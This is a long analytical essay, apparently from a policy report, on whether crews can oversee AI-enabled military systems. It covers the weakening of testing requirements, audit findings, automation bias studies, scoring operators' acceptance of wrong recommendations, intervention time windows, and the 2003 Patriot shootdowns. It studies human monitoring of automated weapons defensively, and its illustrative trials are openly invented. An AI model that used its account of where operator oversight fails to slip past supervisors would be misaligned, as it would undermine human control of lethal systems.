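The official who approves the system for the airfield could refuse, sign the explanation and accept that the task force will record a risk of inaction. Conditional approval, an option in the counter-drone memorandum, might be better. It could let the crew use automatic mode with up to six tracks, require a person to approve each launch above that number, and expire after 90 days unless a redesigned screen passes a new trial. The airfield would get its defence at once, and the people responsible for the screen would have a deadline. But the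 official must first decide whether missing two wrong engagements in five is a "manageable" risk, a term the announcement doesn't define.

Someone higher up could also remove the requirement for the trial. The January strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 and the department's testing manuals are internal policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive much of what they require. The strategy names test and evaluation in a list headed by the word "blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is one of the obstacles, although the strategy could mean removing obstacles *to* testing, such as a shortage of ranges. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth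 used similar wording in a January speech and said the department was "blowing up these barriers".

The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board that grants waivers. Since August 2025, as GAO explains, the under secretary has also overseen the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which wrote the framework for testing operators and machines together. That office previously reported to the deputy secretary. If it objected to a waiver now, its objection would go to the under secretary.

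Congress created a more independent check in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defense secretary and to Congress and has no programme to promote. For major programmes, the director approves the plans for operational tests, then judges whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. By law, such a programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has finished its initial operational tests and the director has reported. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that law. The director has no veto, so a secretary may still buy a system that did badly in testing, but Congress will have the report.

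In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that the office duplicated work elsewhere in the department. The remaining staff also have to cover ships, aircraft and missiles, so few can specialise in how crews supervise AI. The office may miss many AI systems anyway, because a cheap drone or a software update can be far smaller than the programmes the production rule was written for.

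Suppliers have less room to intervene than before. The January strategy requires officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, which would stop a company from imposing tighter limits. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system on which the armed forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule has a sound purpose, because a vendor should not be able to switch off an air defence during an attack. But it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault in its own model needs the government's approval before it can shut the model down or materially change it.

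Congress could turn some of the testing policies into law, which would put them outside the board's authority. The annual defence bill, where such rules are usually made, was still pending in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the new command in the bill as doubtful. The organisers have written that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities as necessary.

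The politics may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Senator Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. In September, Reed and two colleagues wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies were putting the adoption of AI ahead of governing it, according to Military Times. A committee chair can call officials to testify about a failed test only if the chair knows the test took place.

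Britain relies more on binding internal rules. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI. Its first part is a binding directive that requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. A tester with a bad result can therefore take it to a named person, but that officer works for the organisation that wants the system and so is less independent of the programme than the American director.

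### What the auditors found

GAO's October 2026 report provides some evidence on how American programmes follow their own guidance. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one use of AI, such as recognising targets, processing surveillance or supporting tactical decisions. Because GAO selected the cases, the answers can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole department.

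The survey asked about six tenets of responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to apply them. However, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their systems' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that none of the requirements in those four cases matched. On either account, testers would have trouble failing such a system for poor oversight, because they usually test against the requirements a programme has written.

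Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. This is a particular problem for advocates of fielding fast, because a force can't learn from using a system unless someone monitors it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which could explain some of the uncertainty. Six teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations. That may be a good sign, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked hard.

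The reported answers concern the organisation around the operator, where gaps are easier to see, and do not show whether an operator could stop one of these systems. Military Times reports that by April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials did not expect to fill the rest. A council meant to resolve problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of those parts told GAO that during that time they had difficulties that collaboration could have eased.

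GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ, though the report was then only eight days old. The tenets are weaker than they sound because they come from a memo and not from a formal instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out.

### Whether early testing slows a programme down

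Supporters of testing argue that a force can field AI quickly and still control it. The Pentagon's 2022 plan, as GAO summarises it, says responsible AI speeds up adoption by overcoming people's hesitancy. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, and that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. Soldiers might leave the guidebook's hypothetical chemical-attack detector switched off even if a contractor delivered it early.

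The evidence for this reply is suggestive at best. The 2022 plan states a belief about trust, and the difficulties during the council's absence had more to do with cooperation between offices than with trials involving operators. The machine-learning flights on the modified F-16 are better evidence. Engineers kept changing flight-critical software during the programme, while safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI. Having a good way to stop the system let the engineers try new software sooner. But that was a research aircraft with an expert crew, and the result may not carry over to a counter-drone unit trained in a five-day course.

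The time a joint trial takes also depends on preparation. The January strategy's goal is to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The trial at the drone-supervision station needed 96 simulator hours, which is four days with four simulators running six hours a day, and free play adds two more days. A standing team with its scenarios written and its operators on call could probably repeat the trial for a new model and report the results within 30 days, but a programme could not do so if it had to find simulators, recruit operators and agree on pass marks each time.

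## Does the operator get the information needed to govern the system?

Before testers can judge how the sergeant handled the friendly drone, they have to establish what she could have known. If nothing on her screen distinguished it from the hostile drones, the equipment is at fault, and more training won't fix the problem.

### From the sensor to the commander

Information about the drone passes from the radar to the classifier, then to the display, the sergeant and her commander. It can go wrong at every step. The radar gets no reply from the broken transponder, as it would from an enemy drone. The classifier reduces speed, height, route and lack of reply to one word, "hostile", whether the scores were close or far apart. The display may add a red symbol but omit the reason for the label and the age of the data. The sergeant may be looking elsewhere. When she reports "hostile inbound, engaging"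 on the radio, she leaves out any doubt she had. Her commander may know that a reconnaissance unit is bringing its drone home early, but her report gives him no reason to mention it.

To find the weak step, testers can record the same event at each one: the radar's measurements, the classifier's scores, a video of the screen, the sergeant's eye movements, and what she and her commander each believed. They can then start with the earliest record that doesn't match what happened. For an agentic system, testers also need a list of the sources it consulted. Agents may choose their sources and tools while running, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, so information may take a different path in service than in the test.

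### Measuring the quality of information

The Pentagon's framework for joint testing divides information quality into objectivity, utility and interpretability. Objectivity covers accuracy and stated uncertainty. Testers measure accuracy by comparing the software's labels with the truth, and check the stated uncertainty by grouping the labels by confidence. Of 200 tracks that the software marks as 90% likely to be hostile, about 180 should turn out to be hostile. If only 140 do, an operator who takes the 90% figure at face value will trust the labels too much.

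Information is useful to the operator if it is relevant, complete and timely. Testers can check relevance by removing an item from the screen and seeing whether operators make worse decisions. For completeness, experts can list the facts each decision requires, and testers can count how many the screen supplied. Timeliness can be measured as the delay between a measurement and its appearance on the display. If a drone is flying at 30 metres per second and its displayed position is six seconds old, its symbol is 180 metres behind the drone.

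Interpretability covers clarity, brevity and format. Testers can ask operators what a symbol means and count misreadings, time how long operators take to read a message, and compare formats, such as a number with a coloured bar. These qualities conflict, as when a confidence figure beside every track makes the display more complete but also more crowded. Testers therefore need to measure the decisions operators make with the display as well as the display itself.

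Information can also mislead an operator who misunderstands its source. One example in the framework is a classifier that always returns its best guess, while the operator believes it can return "I don't know". Suppose the software at the drone-supervision station learned to recognise launchers, lorries and tanks, and then a drone films a concrete pump. The software scores it 0.41 for launcher, 0.35 for lorry and 0.24 for tank, and the screen shows "launcher". Although the classifier and display have both worked as designed, the operator takes the label as evidence of a match because she expects a question mark when nothing fits.

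The programme could teach operators how the classifier works, display the scores, or have the software return "unidentified" when no score reaches 0.7. The threshold would keep the software from mislabelling the concrete pump. But classifiers can give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data, so testers should include such objects in the tests too. They should also check whether operators who know about the threshold place too much trust in the labels that pass it.

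### Testing what operators understand

A prediction test measures the operator's mental model of the system. Testers show her a set of situations, ask what the software will do in each, and then run it. They have to choose the situations carefully, because an operator who always predicts that the software will be right can score well without knowing when it fails. She scores 95% if the software is right in 38 of 40 situations, but only 50% if it is right in 20 of them.

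Testers can check whether operators know the system's limits by asking them when they would not rely on it and comparing their answers with the weaknesses engineers have found. Testers then need to see whether operators act on this knowledge. A sergeant may say in a classroom that the software mislabels slow targets, yet leave it in automatic mode when slow targets appear.

An experiment on ship navigation gives some support for explaining a system to people before they use it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from collisions. An automated aid recommended turning left or right, and was correct in 28 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. The students knew that it weighed safety, efficiency and the navigation rules. They followed its advice more, and performed better, than students in an earlier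 study, who had followed an 87% reliable aid only 71% of the time. However, the earlier aid had not taken the navigation rules into account, so students may have followed the new aid more simply because its advice fitted what they had learned.

An operator's understanding of an agentic system may also go out of date, since the system can adapt and delegate work in ways she does not see. Testers would have to repeat the prediction test as the system changes.

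Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening now, what it means and what will come next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. They might ask an air-defence operator which tracks are within five kilometres, which have interceptors assigned and which will reach the runway first. They then score the answers against the simulator's log.

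The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions the operator while the mission continues and her screens stay on. Testers signal that a question is waiting, she accepts it when she can, and they time how long she takes to accept and then to answer. Slowness to accept suggests she is busy, while slowness to answer suggests she could not readily find the information. The method suits live trials because nobody can freeze the aircraft. It also gives credit to an operator who knows where to look for a fact she has not memorised.

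Both methods can disturb what they measure. SAGAT interrupts the work and relies partly on memory. A live question about whether track 7 has an interceptor assigned would draw the sergeant's attention to the mislabelled drone. Testers can avoid this by asking about other tracks, or by putting the questions and the inserted faults in separate sessions.

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is cheaper, but like other surveys, it can't reveal what they failed to notice. Ratings of trust are also a poor guide to behaviour. Pharmer and colleagues found relatively low correlations between how much students trusted the aid and how often they followed it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation across individuals between trust in automation and dependence on it.

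Testing operators' situation awareness with objective questions is also not enough. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. An operator who scores well may therefore still let a wrong engagement through, so testers have to count these errors directly.

### Scoring acceptances and rejections

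When a system makes recommendations, testers can count how many correct ones the operators accept and how many wrong ones they reject. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates an operator's ability to tell the two apart from a general habit of agreeing. It uses two measures:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of correct recommendations that operators accept, and *F* is the share of wrong ones that they accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means operators are better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, and a negative *c* means they lean towards agreeing with the system.

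Suppose the airfield's crews review 200 recommended engagements on a plain display and 200 more on a display that also shows the software's reasons. In each set, 150 recommendations are correct and 50 are wrong.

| Result | Plain display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 120 of 150 (80%) | 138 of 150 (92%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
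| All decisions that were right | 75% | 84% |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 1.09 | 1.66 |
| Leaning, *c* | −0.29 | −0.58 |

A programme manager could truthfully report that the new display raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and improved discrimination, even though crews still accepted 20 wrong engagements, as many as before. A tester assessing governability should look first at the second row, then check the first to make sure crews are not rejecting everything.

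### Does showing the machine's reasoning help?

The invented figures follow the pattern of a real experiment. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed little more than how the aid ranked the importance of speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, how the aid calculated its scores, and which conditions, such as rain, the aid had included.

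With the fuller display, students accepted more correct recommendations (Cohen's *d* = 0.57 to 0.70, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as large). Cohen's *d* compares two averages and is unrelated to *d*′. Students were also better overall at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (*d* = 0.32 to 0.39), decided faster and reported less workload. But they rejected no more of the wrong recommendations, and they were more inclined to agree (*d* = 0.45 to 0.63).

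When the aid overlooked a relevant condition, the condition's symbol was missing from the graph on the screen, and students could discover this by comparing the graph with the map. But they had to notice the missing symbol on a display that otherwise looked like a well-reasoned case for the recommendation. People might understandably not bother to check, especially when the advice is usually right.

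About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. When its confidence was lower, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, so they got no better at telling the two apart. Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates in their second experiment. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with icing were less over-reliant on their aid when the display showed its confidence. But that aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by routinely rejecting its low-confidence advice.

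Letting operators choose how much they see does not appear to solve the problem. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a similar task, the first with 73 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants who could choose opened the fuller display on 41% of missions. They opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences. Having the choice did not improve their use of the advice. When participants had no choice, the fuller display made decisions faster but did not improve accuracy. In the group's pooled analysis of its experiments to date, the fuller display still gave better results for accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

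Another possible remedy is to withhold the recommendation so that people have to study the information themselves. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, people seemed to scrutinise the extra information more when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. They were also slower and less accurate without a recommendation.

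Some studies have found drawbacks to transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved the combined accuracy of people and automation. But it also made people depend on automation more, which helps when the machine is right and does harm when it is wrong.

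Many of these results come from students who did versions of one laboratory task and had nothing else to attend to. Experienced operators may do better. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators on information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* includes their work among several realistic studies with experts that generally found better performance. Displaying a machine's reasoning is probably worthwhile, since a crew that rejects correct warnings also puts lives at risk. But a programme should have to show, not assume, that its own display helps supervisors catch errors.

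### Automation bias in military tasks

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, can erode a user's ability to control AI. Military operators have made deadly mistakes by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved defaulted to the automated settings as a matter of practice. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

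*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied such decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right.

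People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, according to the statistical model. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more. However, the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how readily people follow AI advice but is only indirect evidence of how often that advice misleads them.

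Some people in the experiment also heard that the algorithmic adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, while others heard that both were still under way. The first description made people with above-average trust in AI substantially more likely to follow the adviser. What operators hear about a system's test results can therefore affect how they use it, so a trial crew should receive the same briefing as an ordinary unit.

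In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the civilians. Those totals include rounds with correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the model's estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

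Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whether it was an AI or a human. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military education caused the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. They also had good reason to take advice, because they got only 52% correct in practice, barely better than chance, against the cadets' 77%. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of who chooses to enter West Point. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the system gave no alert, as might happen if the sergeant's software labelled a hostile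 drone friendly.

The figures on rejecting correct advice, about 45% of rounds in both groups, are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about four-ninths of those came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds before any are excluded. The total of 516 is so close to this that it probably includes rounds in which correct advice confirmed the cadet's answer. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting the AI. The switches to wrong answers are errors whether or not those rounds are included.

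As for remedies, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust. At the airfield, a designer might put the friendly flight schedule beside each hostile label and require the sergeant to check it. Testers would then need to find out whether she reads the schedule or just clicks past it.

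### Planting wrong recommendations

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well a system performs in the conditions at hand. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists it among the areas to test during development, to avoid costly rework. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. It proposes assessing trustworthiness with checklists of how a programme builds its system. Good results would not guarantee calibrated trust, because operators could still rely far too much on a system that did well on every checklist.

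Testers can measure calibration directly by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones and counting how many of each the operators accept. The overall acceptance rate can match the machine's reliability even when operators can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a crew accepts 80 recommendations at random. On average, the crew will accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones and reject 16 of the 80 correct ones, making 32 mistakes, compared with 20 if it had accepted everything.

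Testers should also compare how crews behave in different conditions. If the software is right 98% of the time in clear weather but only 80% among flocks of birds, a well-calibrated crew will check more labels when birds are present. A crew that accepts 70% of the wrong recommendations in both conditions has not adjusted to the software's lower accuracy among birds.

Testers must plant only errors that operators could detect with the information they have. If a friendly drone looks hostile on every display and nobody on the radio knows it is friendly, the operator can catch the error only by luck. Testers should still report such errors, but as failures in how information reaches the operator.

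Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Crews that see a wrong label every few minutes will start looking for the next one, and they will do better in the test than a unit would in service.

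A trial that reproduces the software's real error rate needs many operators to measure how often they accept wrong recommendations. If the software errs once in 50 recommendations, a session of 50 should contain one error, so 30 operators would have only 30 chances to accept one. If 12 of them did, the best estimate of the acceptance rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Further sessions would add data, although operators who have already caught one error may be more alert for the next. The other 49 recommendations in each session would provide 1,470 chances across the 30 operators to see whether they reject good advice.

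## Can the operator step in before it is too late?

Suppose the designers add the friendly flight schedule to the sergeant's screen, so that she has everything she needs to recognise the drone. She still has to read the schedule and get a command to the interceptor before it hits. Testers can turn the five steps of governing a system into a time budget:

noticing + understanding + deciding + command + machine response ≤ intervention window

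The command time runs from the operator's decision to step in until the order reaches the machine, so it includes searching through menus and any delay on the link. The machine's response time runs from the order's arrival until the machine can no longer do the harm.

A trial counts as a success if the operator steps in before the window closes. For an interceptor, the window closes at the last moment a cancel command can still turn the interceptor away, which testers can establish by testing the machine alone. That moment changes with the target's range and speed, so each trial needs its own deadline. Testers should start the clock at the first detectable sign of misbehaviour. If they start it when the operator first looks at the track, they leave out the time she spent looking elsewhere.

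### A 20-second window

In an invented trial, 30 operators each face two wrong engagements and have 20 seconds to stop each one. In 51 of the 60 cases, the operator stops the interceptor in time, after 14 seconds on average. In five cases the operator acts too late, after 28 seconds on average, and in four the operator never acts.

The average response time is about 15 seconds, well inside the window, yet nine of the 60 interceptors hit a friendly drone. The average leaves out the four worst failures, in which the operator never acted and so had no response time. Testers should therefore report the share of trials in which the operator acted in time, here 85%. With 60 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 92%, and it should be somewhat wider because each operator took part twice.

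If the programme had promised a 90% success rate, this trial could neither confirm nor refute it. To show a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, testers would need 29 operators who all succeeded, or a larger trial with a few failures.

Timing each step separately helps designers find the cause of a late response. The table compares a typical successful trial with one of the late ones.

| Step | Successful trial | Late trial |
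|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Understanding | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Deciding | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Command | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Machine response | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | 14 seconds | 27 seconds |

The late operator lost nine of the 13 extra seconds before noticing anything was wrong. A faster radio link would have saved at most two seconds. The designers should start by finding out what the operator was doing during those 14 seconds. Late operators are often dealing with another machine.

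### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work without attention and how long the operator must spend with it. In its common form, the equation is

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

*NT* is the neglect time, or how long a machine keeps performing acceptably while the operator ignores it. *IT* is the interaction time, or how long the operator needs to bring it back up to standard. If a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, the operator can serve four other drones while the first flies alone. The fan-out is therefore 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones.

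That answer assumes an operator who always turns to the right drone at the right moment, and drones that never need her at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With ten seconds of waiting time (*WT*), the example becomes 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, so the operator can manage about three drones instead of five. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) summarises three sources of waiting. A drone may wait while the operator works out and carries out a solution, while she is busy with other drones, or because she has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise it needs her.

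In their simulation experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. A test that relies on the operator's own task log can miss this kind of waiting, because the log can show a queue but not a drone she has forgotten.

The limit also depends heavily on the task. In a separate simulation published in 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had operators retarget cruise missiles in flight. Performance held up with 12 missiles but fell with 16, and it also fell when operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Missiles that follow a planned route need little attention, so one person could supervise more of them than the three drones in the example. A manufacturer's claim that one soldier can control 12 vehicles therefore means little without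 a description of what the vehicles were doing.

Fan-out is also a poor guide to governability because an operator working at the theoretical maximum has no spare time. Each drone in the example needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75-second cycle, so five drones take up all 75 seconds. Four drones take up 80% of her time, and three take up 60%.

Neglect time also describes ordinary decline in performance, such as a drone drifting away from the most useful search area. A drone that can usually fly alone for five minutes might need stopping within 20 seconds if its boundary file is corrupt. For such faults, testers need to know how long operators take to turn their attention to the drone, because a long average neglect time doesn't give them longer to stop it.

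As a rough calculation, suppose the operator is busy 60% of the time with tasks that each take 15 seconds, finishes each task before looking up, and needs 14 seconds to stop a faulty drone once she is free. If the drone must be stopped within 20 seconds, she will be too late whenever her current task has more than six seconds left. For a fault that appears at a random moment, that happens in about 36% of cases. An alarm that made her break off at once would solve much of the problem, provided the system detected the fault.

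In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn that an operator who fails to attend to a high-priority task in time may cause a catastrophe. They propose computing where an operator's attention should go, so that software can direct it there. Such software needs its own tests, because directing the operator's attention to one drone takes it away from the others.

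AI agents make it harder to calculate whether an operator can step in in time. An agent may delegate work to other agents, so the number of things to supervise can grow during a mission. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* explains that delegation also raises the tempo, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. The paper identifies supervision as one of the assumptions that agents weaken, but it does not assess ways to test supervision, partly because people can learn how far to rely on a machine only if its performance is known and stable.

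### Too much work and too little

Testers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that operators complete after a session. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well operators think they performed. But a single score for an hour-long session can hide two minutes of very high workload, which may be when the fault occurred.

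Other measures follow the work more closely. Testers can use the log to calculate utilisation, the share of time an operator spends on tasks. They can also give her a small second task, such as acknowledging radio calls, and treat slower answers as a sign that she has little attention to spare. Pupil size and heart rate respond to workload within seconds, but a bright screen or a fright can change them too. A good trial compares at least one of these measures with the share of faults stopped in time, because a workload score alone does not show how much work is too much.

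Low workload also causes problems. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on watching radar. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A sergeant whose software handles every track correctly for a week has a similar job, so she may miss an error even though her low utilisation would look reassuring on a chart.

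Automation can also leave people less ready to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which people made decisions with different levels of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had kept part of the task. They attributed the poorer understanding mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system's solution.

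Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found the same trade-off when they combined 18 experiments in 2014. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness, and people performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond helping people analyse information and began selecting actions for them. The airfield's automatic mode is well past that point, so its crews would probably do better than manual crews on ordinary nights but worse when the software is wrong.

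Studies of self-driving cars provide many more measurements, because drivers in simulators often have to take back control. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019. Average takeover times ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had been holding a phone or other device, or looking away from the road, and were quicker if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Takeover times also varied more when the average was longer, so a design with a slow average response tends to have some very slow individual responses.

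A military supervisor would probably be slower to step in than these figures suggest. Most of the drivers received a signal to take over, while the mislabelled drone triggers no alarm. A driver also has only one car to understand and a familiar way of stopping it. On the other hand, soldiers train for emergencies and expect them. The driving studies are a good reason to distrust a single average, but they cannot establish how many seconds to allow for an air-defence crew.

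To test for both kinds of trouble, a programme can introduce the same fault during a surge of traffic and in the second hour of an empty night watch. Testing on watches is slow, because each one takes hours and should contain only one or two faults to keep them rare. Operators should also have worked with the software for several days before the trial, because new users have had no time to become complacent.

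### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both of its crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, published in 2004, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

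The crew had a minute, three times the window in the invented trial. They noticed the track, checked it and made a decision in that time, so they would have done well on a test that measured only their speed. But they had almost no information with which to correct the software. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters through another battery's radio. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a returning British aircraft.

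The inquiry found several faults that tests or training could have exposed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types worldwide but should have been matched much more closely to the threat from Iraq. Training had concentrated on generic threats and not prepared crews to recognise false alarms. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

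About ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review of Patriot. The board found that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. In 2003, though, coalition aircraft made thousands of flights for every ballistic missile Patriot engaged. To use invented but similar numbers, if there were 4,000 friendly flights for every real missile and the software mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile, nearly half of the missile warnings would be false. A crew trained only on real attacks would have no reason to expect so many false warnings. The board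 recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's main actions.

Testers could recreate the problem by showing crews a track that is wrongly labeled "missile" and changes to "aircraft" after 40 seconds. They would count how many crews wait for more information and how many fire in the first 20 seconds. They would also need real missile tracks that look the same at the start, because a crew that always waits may not survive a real attack.

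### The Washington hearing on AI and targeting

A planned air strike leaves more time to step in, but armed forces are using AI to shorten it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that AI tools had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Stanley said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", and elsewhere in the statement that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not say how long a person spent checking each target.

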